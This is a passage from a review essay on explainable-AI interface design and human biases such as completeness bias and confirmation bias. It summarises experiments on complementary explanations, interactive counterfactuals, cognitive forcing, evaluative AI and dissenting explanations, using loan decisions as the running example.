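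Xuan and colleagues doubt that labels are enough. They argue that an explanation leaves out too much to list, that readers have to understand a disclaimer before they can use it, and that disclaimers could reduce trust and engagement. A designer can keep the list short by running a reading test and writing labels only for the most common mistakes. Less trust can also be good if people trusted the explanation too much. But a label can't answer the reader's original question. If she wants to know what would lower her risk, she still won't know after reading that the chart doesn't show it.

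### Pairing explanations that fill each other's gaps

Xuan and colleagues therefore propose complementary explanations, which are pairs chosen so that each explanation gives the information readers tend to wrongly infer from the other. Their main example is a model that predicts heart attack risk. A feature attribution shows that cholesterol contributed most to one person's result, so he may conclude that lowering his cholesterol would be enough to change the prediction. A counterfactual shows that a small drop in blood pressure together with more exercise would change it. On its own, the counterfactual might make him think that blood pressure and exercise contributed most to his result, but the attribution shows that cholesterol did.

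They describe how much a second explanation adds with a formula:

IG(Y, X) = H(Y) − I(X; Y)

Here X is the explanation the reader already has, and Y is the one a designer might add. H(Y) is the amount of understandable information in Y, I(X; Y) is the amount X and Y share, and IG, the "information gain", is H(Y) − I(X; Y). If an attribution chart conveys six facts and the reader already knows two of them from a counterfactual, the gain is 6 − 2 = 4.

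The best pair of explanations has some overlap, but not much, so it may not be the pair with the largest gain. A chart of global feature importance might convey six facts with no overlap, for a gain of 6, but Xuan and colleagues advise against pairing it with a counterfactual because readers would struggle to connect a ranking for all cases with advice about one case. They also advise against pairs that overlap too much, such as decision rules and counterfactuals, which both describe the input values that lead to an outcome.

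H and I come from information theory, where researchers calculate them from probabilities, but Xuan and colleagues don't define probabilities for explanations. They suggest estimating H from things like the number of inputs or new concepts, so two designers could get different answers for the same pair. The formula also gives every new fact the same weight, whether or not it corrects a common mistake. It is more useful as a reminder to check for gaps and repetition than as a measurement.

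A good pair of explanations can still leave important gaps. The three models described earlier give identical bars of 5 and 5 for a steady job and a clean payment record. One gives 10 points only for having both, another gives 5 points for each, and the third gives 10 points for having at least one. If the bank lends to anyone with at least 8 points, an applicant who has both would still get the loan after losing her job under the third model, but not under the first two. A counterfactual would therefore distinguish the third model from the others. But a reader given both the bars and the counterfactual still couldn't tell which of the first two models the bank uses, even though losing her job would lower the applicant's score to 0 under the first and 5 under the second.

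The paper proposes the pairs but doesn't test them on readers. The planned comparison with labels would be the right test, because pairs are harder to build and take longer to read. Pairs could also introduce a new error if readers treat agreement between the two explanations as proof of a conclusion that neither supports, as one participant did in the interviews for *Explanation Navigator*.

### Letting readers explore the model

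An interactive explanation lets readers find what a fixed one leaves out, for example by changing an applicant's debt and seeing how the score changes. Researchers have tested interactive explanations more than they have tested labels or remainder bars. *Explaining Decision-Making Algorithms through UI* (Cheng, Wang and colleagues, 2019) compared interactive and static explanations of an algorithm that assessed student applications. People who used the interactive versions understood the algorithm better and felt they understood it better, but they took more time.

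*Counterfactual explanations with varying parameter control* (Kölmel, Becker and colleagues, 2026) summarises two later, less encouraging experiments. Clara Bove and colleagues (2022) found that an interactive display for an insurance scenario made people more satisfied but didn't improve their understanding. Liu and colleagues (2021) found that people with interactive explanations still did no better than the AI alone, although they rated the AI's help more highly for some models.

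Interactive versions often give people more information as well as more control, so it is hard to know which helped. Kölmel and colleagues tried to separate the two in a laboratory experiment with 64 students. The students spent 30 minutes exploring counterfactuals for a model whose inputs were labelled A to E so that they couldn't rely on background knowledge. Everyone could request as many counterfactuals as they liked. The settings for generating them stayed fixed for one group and changed at random for another. The third group used sliders to control how readily each input changed, and could exclude inputs completely.

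| Average result | Fixed settings | Random settings | User control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on a test of understanding (out of 10) | 7.7 | 7.7 | 7.4 |
| Own rating of understanding (1 to 7) | 4.3 | 3.5 | 3.1 |
| Mental demand | 10.1 | 12.4 | 14.6 |
| Frustration | 9.3 | 7.9 | 12.8 |

Control over the settings made people explore more, but they didn't understand the model better, and they found the task more tiring and frustrating. With only about 21 people per group, the experiment could have missed a small benefit. The results are compatible with control raising scores by roughly 0.6 points or lowering them by about twice as much. The model was also simple, and most people did well without any control. The two groups didn't have exactly the same information either, because people with fixed settings couldn't exclude an input to see what the model would do without it.

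People with sliders felt they understood the model less than people with fixed settings did, even though the two groups scored similarly. Kölmel and colleagues suggest that the fixed display may have produced an illusion of explanatory depth. Perhaps the sliders made people more aware of what they didn't know. But frustration could also have made them underrate their understanding, and the experiment can't show which group's ratings were more accurate.

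The people with control excluded inputs in about a third of the available settings, compared with 14% when the system chose at random. Kölmel and colleagues interpret this as simplifying the task. Excluding inputs may be a sensible way to isolate one input's effect, but it also recreates the problem of selective display, since a reader who hides an input may forget that the model uses it. Someone with a theory could also keep excluding inputs she considers irrelevant and never find out that they matter.

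Kölmel and colleagues recommend guiding people through the controls, for example by suggesting a "what if" question to test a particular idea, but they didn't test this recommendation. In the loan example, the interface might suggest changing the applicant's postcode because the chart omits it. That would direct her to a gap she might not have thought to explore.

### Whether more information overwhelms readers

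All these remedies add material to the screen, and people who can't cope with it may understand less. In Xuan and colleagues' reading test, the format that showed the whole model was the hardest to understand. Huysmans and colleagues also found that people answered less accurately and less confidently when a model's representation was larger.

But extra information can help. In *Investigating the Intelligibility of Plural Counterfactual Examples for Non-Expert Users*, Bove, Lesot and colleagues (2023) gave people either one counterfactual or several for a loan application. People who saw several understood the model better and were more satisfied. A single counterfactual can leave out other ways to get the loan, and showing several is a tested remedy for that gap.

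Anik and Bunt's experiment supports both sides. The detailed descriptions significantly increased mental effort, but only to a moderate 3.5 on a seven-point scale, and people consistently preferred them. The descriptions also made people feel that they understood more, but it is unclear whether they did. The researchers tested understanding by asking people to criticise the AI system, and found it hard to mark the criticisms as right or wrong.

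The kind of information probably matters more than the amount. Someone who can read one counterfactual can read another without learning anything new, and each one answers a question she already has. With a full decision tree or a row of sliders, she first has to learn how it works. That would explain why several counterfactuals helped in one experiment while sliders for generating them only added effort in another, though the experiments differed in many other ways.

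Progressive disclosure hides details until people click for them. Anik and Bunt tested it with their summary and detailed descriptions, and found that it made people feel that they learned more but didn't reliably reduce mental effort. Readers who think an explanation is already complete also have no reason to click, which limits progressive disclosure as a remedy for completeness bias. A remainder bar or a warning about a common mistake should therefore be visible from the start, while the list of seventeen hidden inputs can stay behind a click.

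## Interface changes that make readers test their own view

A loan officer can learn from a warning label what a chart leaves out, but the label gives her no reason to doubt what she already believes. Designers have tried to make people question their beliefs, for example by having them answer before they see the AI's output, showing them arguments on both sides and asking them questions.

Most experiments on these designs measured overreliance, but people can rely less on an AI without becoming more open-minded. If an interface made the officer ignore the AI and keep all her own answers, her overreliance would be zero because she would never follow a wrong output. But she would also never learn from an explanation that showed she was mistaken. A remedy for confirmation bias has to make people give up their views when they have good reason to, and a design that only makes them resist the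 AI could make them less likely to do so.

### Seeing a system's strengths or weaknesses first

People form a view of an AI system from the first cases they see. In *On the Importance of User Backgrounds and Impressions*, Nourani, Roy and colleagues tested how much the order of the cases matters. They gave students a tool that searched 30 cooking videos for particular actions, objects and places. The students used it to check whether kitchen staff followed rules such as "Carrots are only cut on rectangular cutting boards". Four rules involved things the tool recognised well, and four involved things it often got wrong.

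The analysis covers 110 students. About half started with the rules that showed the tool's strengths, and the rest started with those that showed its weaknesses. In each group, about half also saw explanations, which showed the video segments behind each answer and what the tool had detected in them.

Students who saw the weaknesses first made fewer mistakes about the rules, but they underestimated how well the tool recognised the things it was good at. Both effects were modest, each accounting for about 6% of the variation. The researchers had expected explanations to reduce the influence of first impressions on how much students relied on the tool, but found no sign that they did. Explanations made students more confident when they predicted the tool's output, but their predictions were about 60% correct with or without explanations, where guessing would give 50%.

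Someone who follows Bayes' rule would reach the same belief from the same eight pieces of evidence in any order. However, the students chose their own searches, so the two groups may not have seen the same evidence. Those who started with weaknesses also reported using the explanations less.

The experiment measured reliance and first impressions, not confirmation bias. To test for it, the researchers would have had to ask students halfway through how accurate they thought the tool was, then check whether those who rated it low gave too little weight to its later successes.

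Nourani and colleagues suggest starting user training with a system's strengths but including some errors and explaining why they happen. They haven't tested this approach. It could stop people from settling on a view too early, but a designer would need to know in advance which outputs were wrong.

### Making people think before they accept an answer

Cognitive forcing means adding a step that makes people think before they accept AI advice. Doctors already use checklists and diagnostic time-outs for this purpose. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three forcing designs on 199 people from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small online jobs.

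Participants saw photos of meals. They had to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and replace it with something similar in flavour but low in carbohydrates. A simulated AI suggested replacements and explained each one with its estimated carbohydrate reduction and flavour similarity. It identified the right ingredient to remove 75% of the time. The three forcing designs were:

- **On demand:** people had to click a button to see the suggestion and explanation.
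- **Update:** people gave their own answer first, then saw the AI's and could revise theirs.
- **Wait:** people saw a message that the AI was processing the image for 30 seconds before the suggestion appeared.

Other participants either saw the suggestion and explanation immediately or worked without the AI. The table shows how often people chose the right ingredient to remove. The column for correct suggestions is calculated from the other two.

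| Design | AI right | AI wrong | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 40% | 49% | 42% |
| Explanation shown immediately | 72% | 8% | 56% |
| Cognitive forcing | 67% | 27% | 57% |

When the AI was wrong, people chose the ingredient it suggested 64% of the time if they saw the explanation immediately and 48% of the time with forcing. Forcing reduced overreliance, but people with forcing still did much worse on these questions than people with no AI. Forcing also didn't significantly improve overall performance. Anyone who accepted every suggestion would have removed the right ingredient 75% of the time, more often than people did with any of the designs.

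*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) describes the drawback of forcing as less reliance on correct predictions, which fits the fall from 72% to 67%. Forcing raised people's accuracy by 19 points when the AI was wrong and lowered it by about 5 when the AI was right. If those figures held for other AI systems, the two effects would cancel out with an AI that was right 79% of the time. With an AI that was right 95% of the time, forcing would lower people's accuracy by nearly 4 points. The real figures would probably change with the AI's accuracy, but the calculation shows why forcing suits less accurate systems better than more accurate ones.

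When the AI made a mistake in this experiment, it had failed to recognise the ingredient with the most carbohydrates, so that ingredient was missing from the list it showed. Someone who had already noticed the rice in the photo could see that the list didn't include it. Forcing may therefore have reduced completeness bias by making people look at the meal before the AI's account of it, though the researchers didn't test this.

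They did not measure confirmation bias either. No one recorded what participants believed about carbohydrates, or varied whether the explanations agreed with those beliefs.

### How much people dislike forcing

Participants disliked forcing less than summaries of the experiment suggest. On a five-point scale, they rated their wish to use the system frequently at 3.62 with forcing and 3.78 without it, and their trust at 3.72 and 3.91. Neither difference was significant, but they found the forcing designs significantly more complex (2.95 compared with 2.64).

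Buçinca and colleagues claim a trade-off mainly because people who liked or trusted a design more did worse when the AI was wrong. But people who trust an AI are more likely to follow its mistakes under any design, so these correlations don't show that forcing made people unhappy.

A forced delay also takes time. At 30 seconds a file, a loan officer with 40 files would spend 20 minutes a day waiting.

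### Whether answering first entrenches the answer

Answering first could make confirmation bias worse, because it gives people a view to defend. The researchers expected people using the waiting design to form a hypothesis during the delay and then check whether the explanation supported it. That check resembles the positive testing that misled Wason's students. A reader who looks only for support can usually find some in a chart with several bars.

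The results suggest that people didn't cling to their first answers. On the questions where the AI was wrong, people without an AI got 49% right, so people who answered first should have started at about that level. The forcing groups got 27% right. If the answer-first group was typical of the three, its participants abandoned at least 45% of their correct first answers after seeing the AI's suggestion. That assumption is reasonable because the three designs didn't differ significantly, but the published averages don't confirm it.

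Participants had little reason to defend a guess about carbohydrates, however. A loan officer who has written a recommendation under her own name may defend it more stubbornly. In Spillner and colleagues' experiment on student dropout, people kept their first answers too often, but everyone answered first, so the experiment can't show whether answering first caused the problem. Nourani and colleagues also describe experiments by Siek and Arkes in which people predicted jurors' opinions with help from a statistical model. People generally preferred their gut feelings to the model, even after the researchers told them it was 77% accurate.

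Other researchers have the opposite concern, that people who answer first may improve only because they move towards the AI's answer, including when it is wrong. *Exploring the impact of explainable AI and cognitive capabilities on users' decisions* (Cau and Spano, 2025) cites several studies that raise this concern. If so, answering first would be a poor defence against overreliance, but people would hardly be entrenched in their own views.

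Testing whether answering first entrenches a belief is awkward, because researchers usually measure confirmation bias by recording participants' beliefs at the start, which already makes them answer first. Researchers could instead ask a random half of participants for their belief, then show everyone a chart that contradicts the most common one. The two halves should hold the same beliefs on average before they see the chart. If 45% of those who had recorded an answer held the common belief afterwards, compared with 30% of the others, answering first would have raised the share by 15 percentage points.

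### Who benefits from forcing

Buçinca and colleagues report that forcing helped people more if they had a high need for cognition, a personality trait that describes how much someone enjoys effortful thinking. They worry that forcing could widen the gap between users.

The evidence that forcing helps people high in the trait more than people low in it is weak. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised the share of completely correct answers (the right ingredient and the best replacement) from 2% to 11% among people high in the trait. Among people low in it, the share rose from 3% to 6%, which was not significant. The difference between those two gains is only about 1.4 times its standard error. Both groups improved significantly at choosing the right ingredient, from 8% to 29% among people high in the trait and from 9% to 26% among people low in it.

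*Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think*, published in Communications of the ACM, reports a similar pattern in a study of 1,000 students by researchers at Beijing Normal University. The students' general willingness to think hard affected how they treated ChatGPT's answers more than their wish to check a particular claim did.

Cau and Spano asked 288 people to accept or reject eight loan requests with no AI, with an AI's prediction alone, or with a prediction and one of four types of explanation. People with a high need for cognition were not significantly more accurate than the others, and they didn't report a significantly different mental load.

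Their experiment showed the AI's output immediately, without forcing, so the two results may be compatible. Perhaps the trait matters only when people have to do something to get help. Two music recommendation experiments by Millecamp and colleagues, which Cau and Spano review, fit this idea. When people had to open the explanations themselves, the explanations made people low in the trait more confident and those high in it less confident. When the explanations were always visible, the trait had no effect on how people perceived them.

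But a nutrition experiment by Gajos and Mamykina doesn't fit so well. People high in the trait learned more from explanations even though they didn't have to answer first. The AI gave explanations without a recommendation, though, so people still had to work out the answer themselves.

Designers can't learn from these studies who is most prone to confirmation bias. People who enjoy thinking might use the extra effort to find better arguments for what they already believe.

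### Evidence for and against each option

Forcing keeps the AI's recommendation but tries to change when people see it. Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI Is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, proposes dropping the recommendation in many cases. He compares two imaginary friends. Bluster tells you what to do and then justifies it. Prudence asks what you're thinking of doing and gives you evidence for and against it. Miller calls Prudence's approach "evaluative AI".

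A conventional tool would show a loan officer the recommendation "refuse" and the reasons for it. With an evaluative tool, she might enter "approve" and see that a steady income supports her choice and missed payments count against it. She could then ask about refusing or offering a smaller loan.

Miller argues that people often go wrong by fixating on one hypothesis and seeking only evidence that supports it. His argument addresses confirmation bias more directly than most work on forcing does. He also objects to treating intuition as a problem, citing a gastroenterology study in which doctors' intuition produced better diagnoses than systematic hypothesis testing. A tool that made experienced doctors reason everything out might therefore keep them from using some of their skill.

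His paper sets out a position but does not test it. He mentions that only three of more than 100 people at a talk preferred Bluster, but they were voting on a description by an advocate of the alternative, and the name "Bluster" would itself put most people off.

Le, Miller and colleagues, in *Towards the New XAI*, turned the idea into a working method based on the weight of evidence. This is the logarithm of a ratio:

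weight = log₂ [P(evidence if the hypothesis is true) / P(evidence if it is false)]

A positive weight supports the hypothesis and a negative one counts against it. For the earlier reader who thinks income matters most to a model, a chart with income at the top has a weight of log₂(0.8/0.6), or about +0.4, and a chart with another feature at the top has a weight of log₂(0.2/0.4), or −1. Each weight takes into account how likely the chart would be if the hypothesis were false, which people tend to neglect.

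In the experiments, people made more accurate decisions with this method than with recommendations, but were slightly more likely to reject the AI when they should have followed it. These results measure accuracy and reliance, so they don't show whether people became fairer to evidence against their own view.

These interface changes may not make readers test their own view. An evaluative tool lets the user choose which options to examine, so someone could ask only about her favourite. Showing evidence on both sides may not be enough either, since it did not make the students in Lord, Ross and Lepper's death-penalty study more moderate.

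The approach shows the officer what the evidence suggests about the applicant, while most explanations, such as a SHAP chart, show what affected the model's score. Evidence about one applicant's finances won't help her much if she wants to know whether the model treats self-employed people unfairly.

Miller recommends evaluative AI for medium- and high-stakes decisions that people make infrequently and have time to consider. Deciding on a large business loan might fit that description better than deciding on 40 credit-card applications in one morning.

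### Arguments on both sides of an AI's answer

A language model can argue for an answer and against it. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, people judged whether claims were true. Some read a one-sided explanation of the model's verdict, while others read a "contrastive" explanation with an argument for each side. (Miller uses "contrastive" for explanations that support the AI's recommendation and reject the alternatives, which is nearly the opposite.)

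People judged claims significantly more accurately after reading arguments for and against a claim than after reading a one-sided explanation that was wrong. But when the one-sided explanation was right, reading both arguments lowered their accuracy from 87% to 73%. Readers who see both sides no longer have a single answer that is easy to accept and often correct, and a model can write a convincing argument for a false claim.

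The 14-point fall does more harm if the model is usually right. If the model gives the right explanation for 80% of claims, two-sided explanations would have to raise accuracy by more than 56 points on the other 20% to improve accuracy overall. If the model is right half the time, a gain of more than 14 points would be enough. In the experiment, two-sided explanations were not significantly better than passages retrieved from outside sources, whether the one-sided explanation was right or wrong.

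*Dissenting Explanations* (2023) keeps the AI's prediction and adds an argument against it. A developer finds a second model that disagrees about the case and uses its explanation as the argument. In the paper's test, people judged whether reviews were deceptive, which they can't check directly, and the opposing arguments reduced overreliance on the AI. The paper makes no claim beyond that task. The reviews were also hard for the main model, and its explanation alone did not significantly help people.

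Both experiments measured accuracy or reliance on the AI, not confirmation bias, which a dissenting explanation could even strengthen. Suppose the AI recommends refusing an application and the dissenting explanation gives reasons to approve it. Those reasons would challenge an officer who already wanted to refuse, but an officer who wanted to approve could use them to dismiss a correct prediction. To counter confirmation bias, the interface would have to present arguments against the reader's initial view instead of the AI's prediction, so it would need that view as an input.

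Even then, contradiction might not help much, as Batista and Griffiths found with their number puzzles.

### Questions and unfinished explanations

An interface can also make people examine their reasoning by asking a question instead of making a statement. Valdemar Danry and colleagues tested this in *Don't Just Tell Me, Ask Me* (2023). They gave 204 people statements about divisive social issues and asked whether the reasoning was logically valid. Some people saw an AI's explanation of why the reasoning was right or wrong, and others saw the same kind of information as a question. The questions helped people recognise flawed statements better than the explanations did.

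If the claim is "self-employed people are bad risks because my last two defaulters were self-employed", the interface might show the question "If two self-employed people defaulted, does it follow that most would?" The reader then has to justify the step from two cases to most cases herself, and may notice that she can't.

The experiment tested whether people could judge the logic of arguments about divisive statements. It did not test whether they favoured arguments for their own side, although divisive statements suit that question because people have views about them. The AI was also always correct, so the experiment did not show how its questions affect people when it is wrong. A question based on a wrong output could lead readers to doubt a sound argument, and they might find a mistaken answer more convincing if they reached it themselves than if the AI had told them.

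A partial explanation makes people work out part of the answer themselves. De Jong and colleagues proposed it in *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* (2025) as a form of cognitive forcing, which is meant to reduce overreliance on AI. For example, an interface might list a loan applicant's income and debts but leave the loan officer to work out whether the applicant can afford the repayments.

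A design that leaves out part of the explanation poses a risk for readers with completeness bias. If the explanation looks like an ordinary short chart, the officer may assume the missing part is unimportant instead of working it out. The explanation therefore has to look unfinished, like a worksheet with a blank space.

*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) applies forcing to AI writing tools. It measures trust, overreliance and how much critical thinking people believe they did. The last measure needs careful interpretation, because someone who collects arguments for her own view may well feel she has thought critically.

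### Attempts to measure confirmation bias itself

Ha and Kim tried to reduce confirmation bias directly. They tested twelve versions of an interface, each pairing one of four debiasing strategies with one of three types of explanation. The strategies gave people extra information or changed how they received it. Each participant used only one version. Giving people information beforehand reduced the bias. People trusted the AI more with text explanations than with visual ones, and text was particularly useful to those who decided quickly.

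Advance information could work like Tešić and Hahn's warning, by telling people about a mistake before they make it. It could also help people judge how much weight to give an explanation. An officer who knows from the start that a tool's charts are right nine times out of ten has less excuse to dismiss one because she dislikes it.

But Ha and Kim say they measured confirmation bias "toward AI systems", which may be closer to a favourable expectation of the AI than to a belief about the case in front of the reader. If so, their remedy may have made people less ready to accept the AI's output. That isn't the same as making them more willing to change their minds. The higher trust in text explanations isn't clearly a benefit either.

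Hinduja, Ebel and colleagues (2025) report a less encouraging result in *Confirmation Bias in Human-AI Interactions*. They studied people reasoning with an AI over several steps, and looked for confirmation bias both in how people treated individual pieces of information and in their overall belief. They also tested whether interacting with the AI, or receiving guidance on how to prompt it, affected this bias.

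Confirmation bias strongly persisted in people's overall beliefs. Neither the AI nor the guidance significantly changed it, even though the AI was better than groups of people at identifying credible information.

These results are preliminary, and an effect that isn't statistically significant may still exist. The experiment was also about information in general, not explanations of a model. But it measured the right outcome, which few of the experiments on forcing or dissent did.

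Separating readers' judgments of individual snippets from their overall beliefs is useful for testing explanations too. A loan officer might read each chart fairly, admit that several contradict her theory about self-employed borrowers, and treat every one as an exception. If an interface asked her only to rate each chart, she would appear to be a careful reader. It would also have to ask her about self-employed borrowers in general, before the first chart and again after the last, to find out whether her theory had changed.
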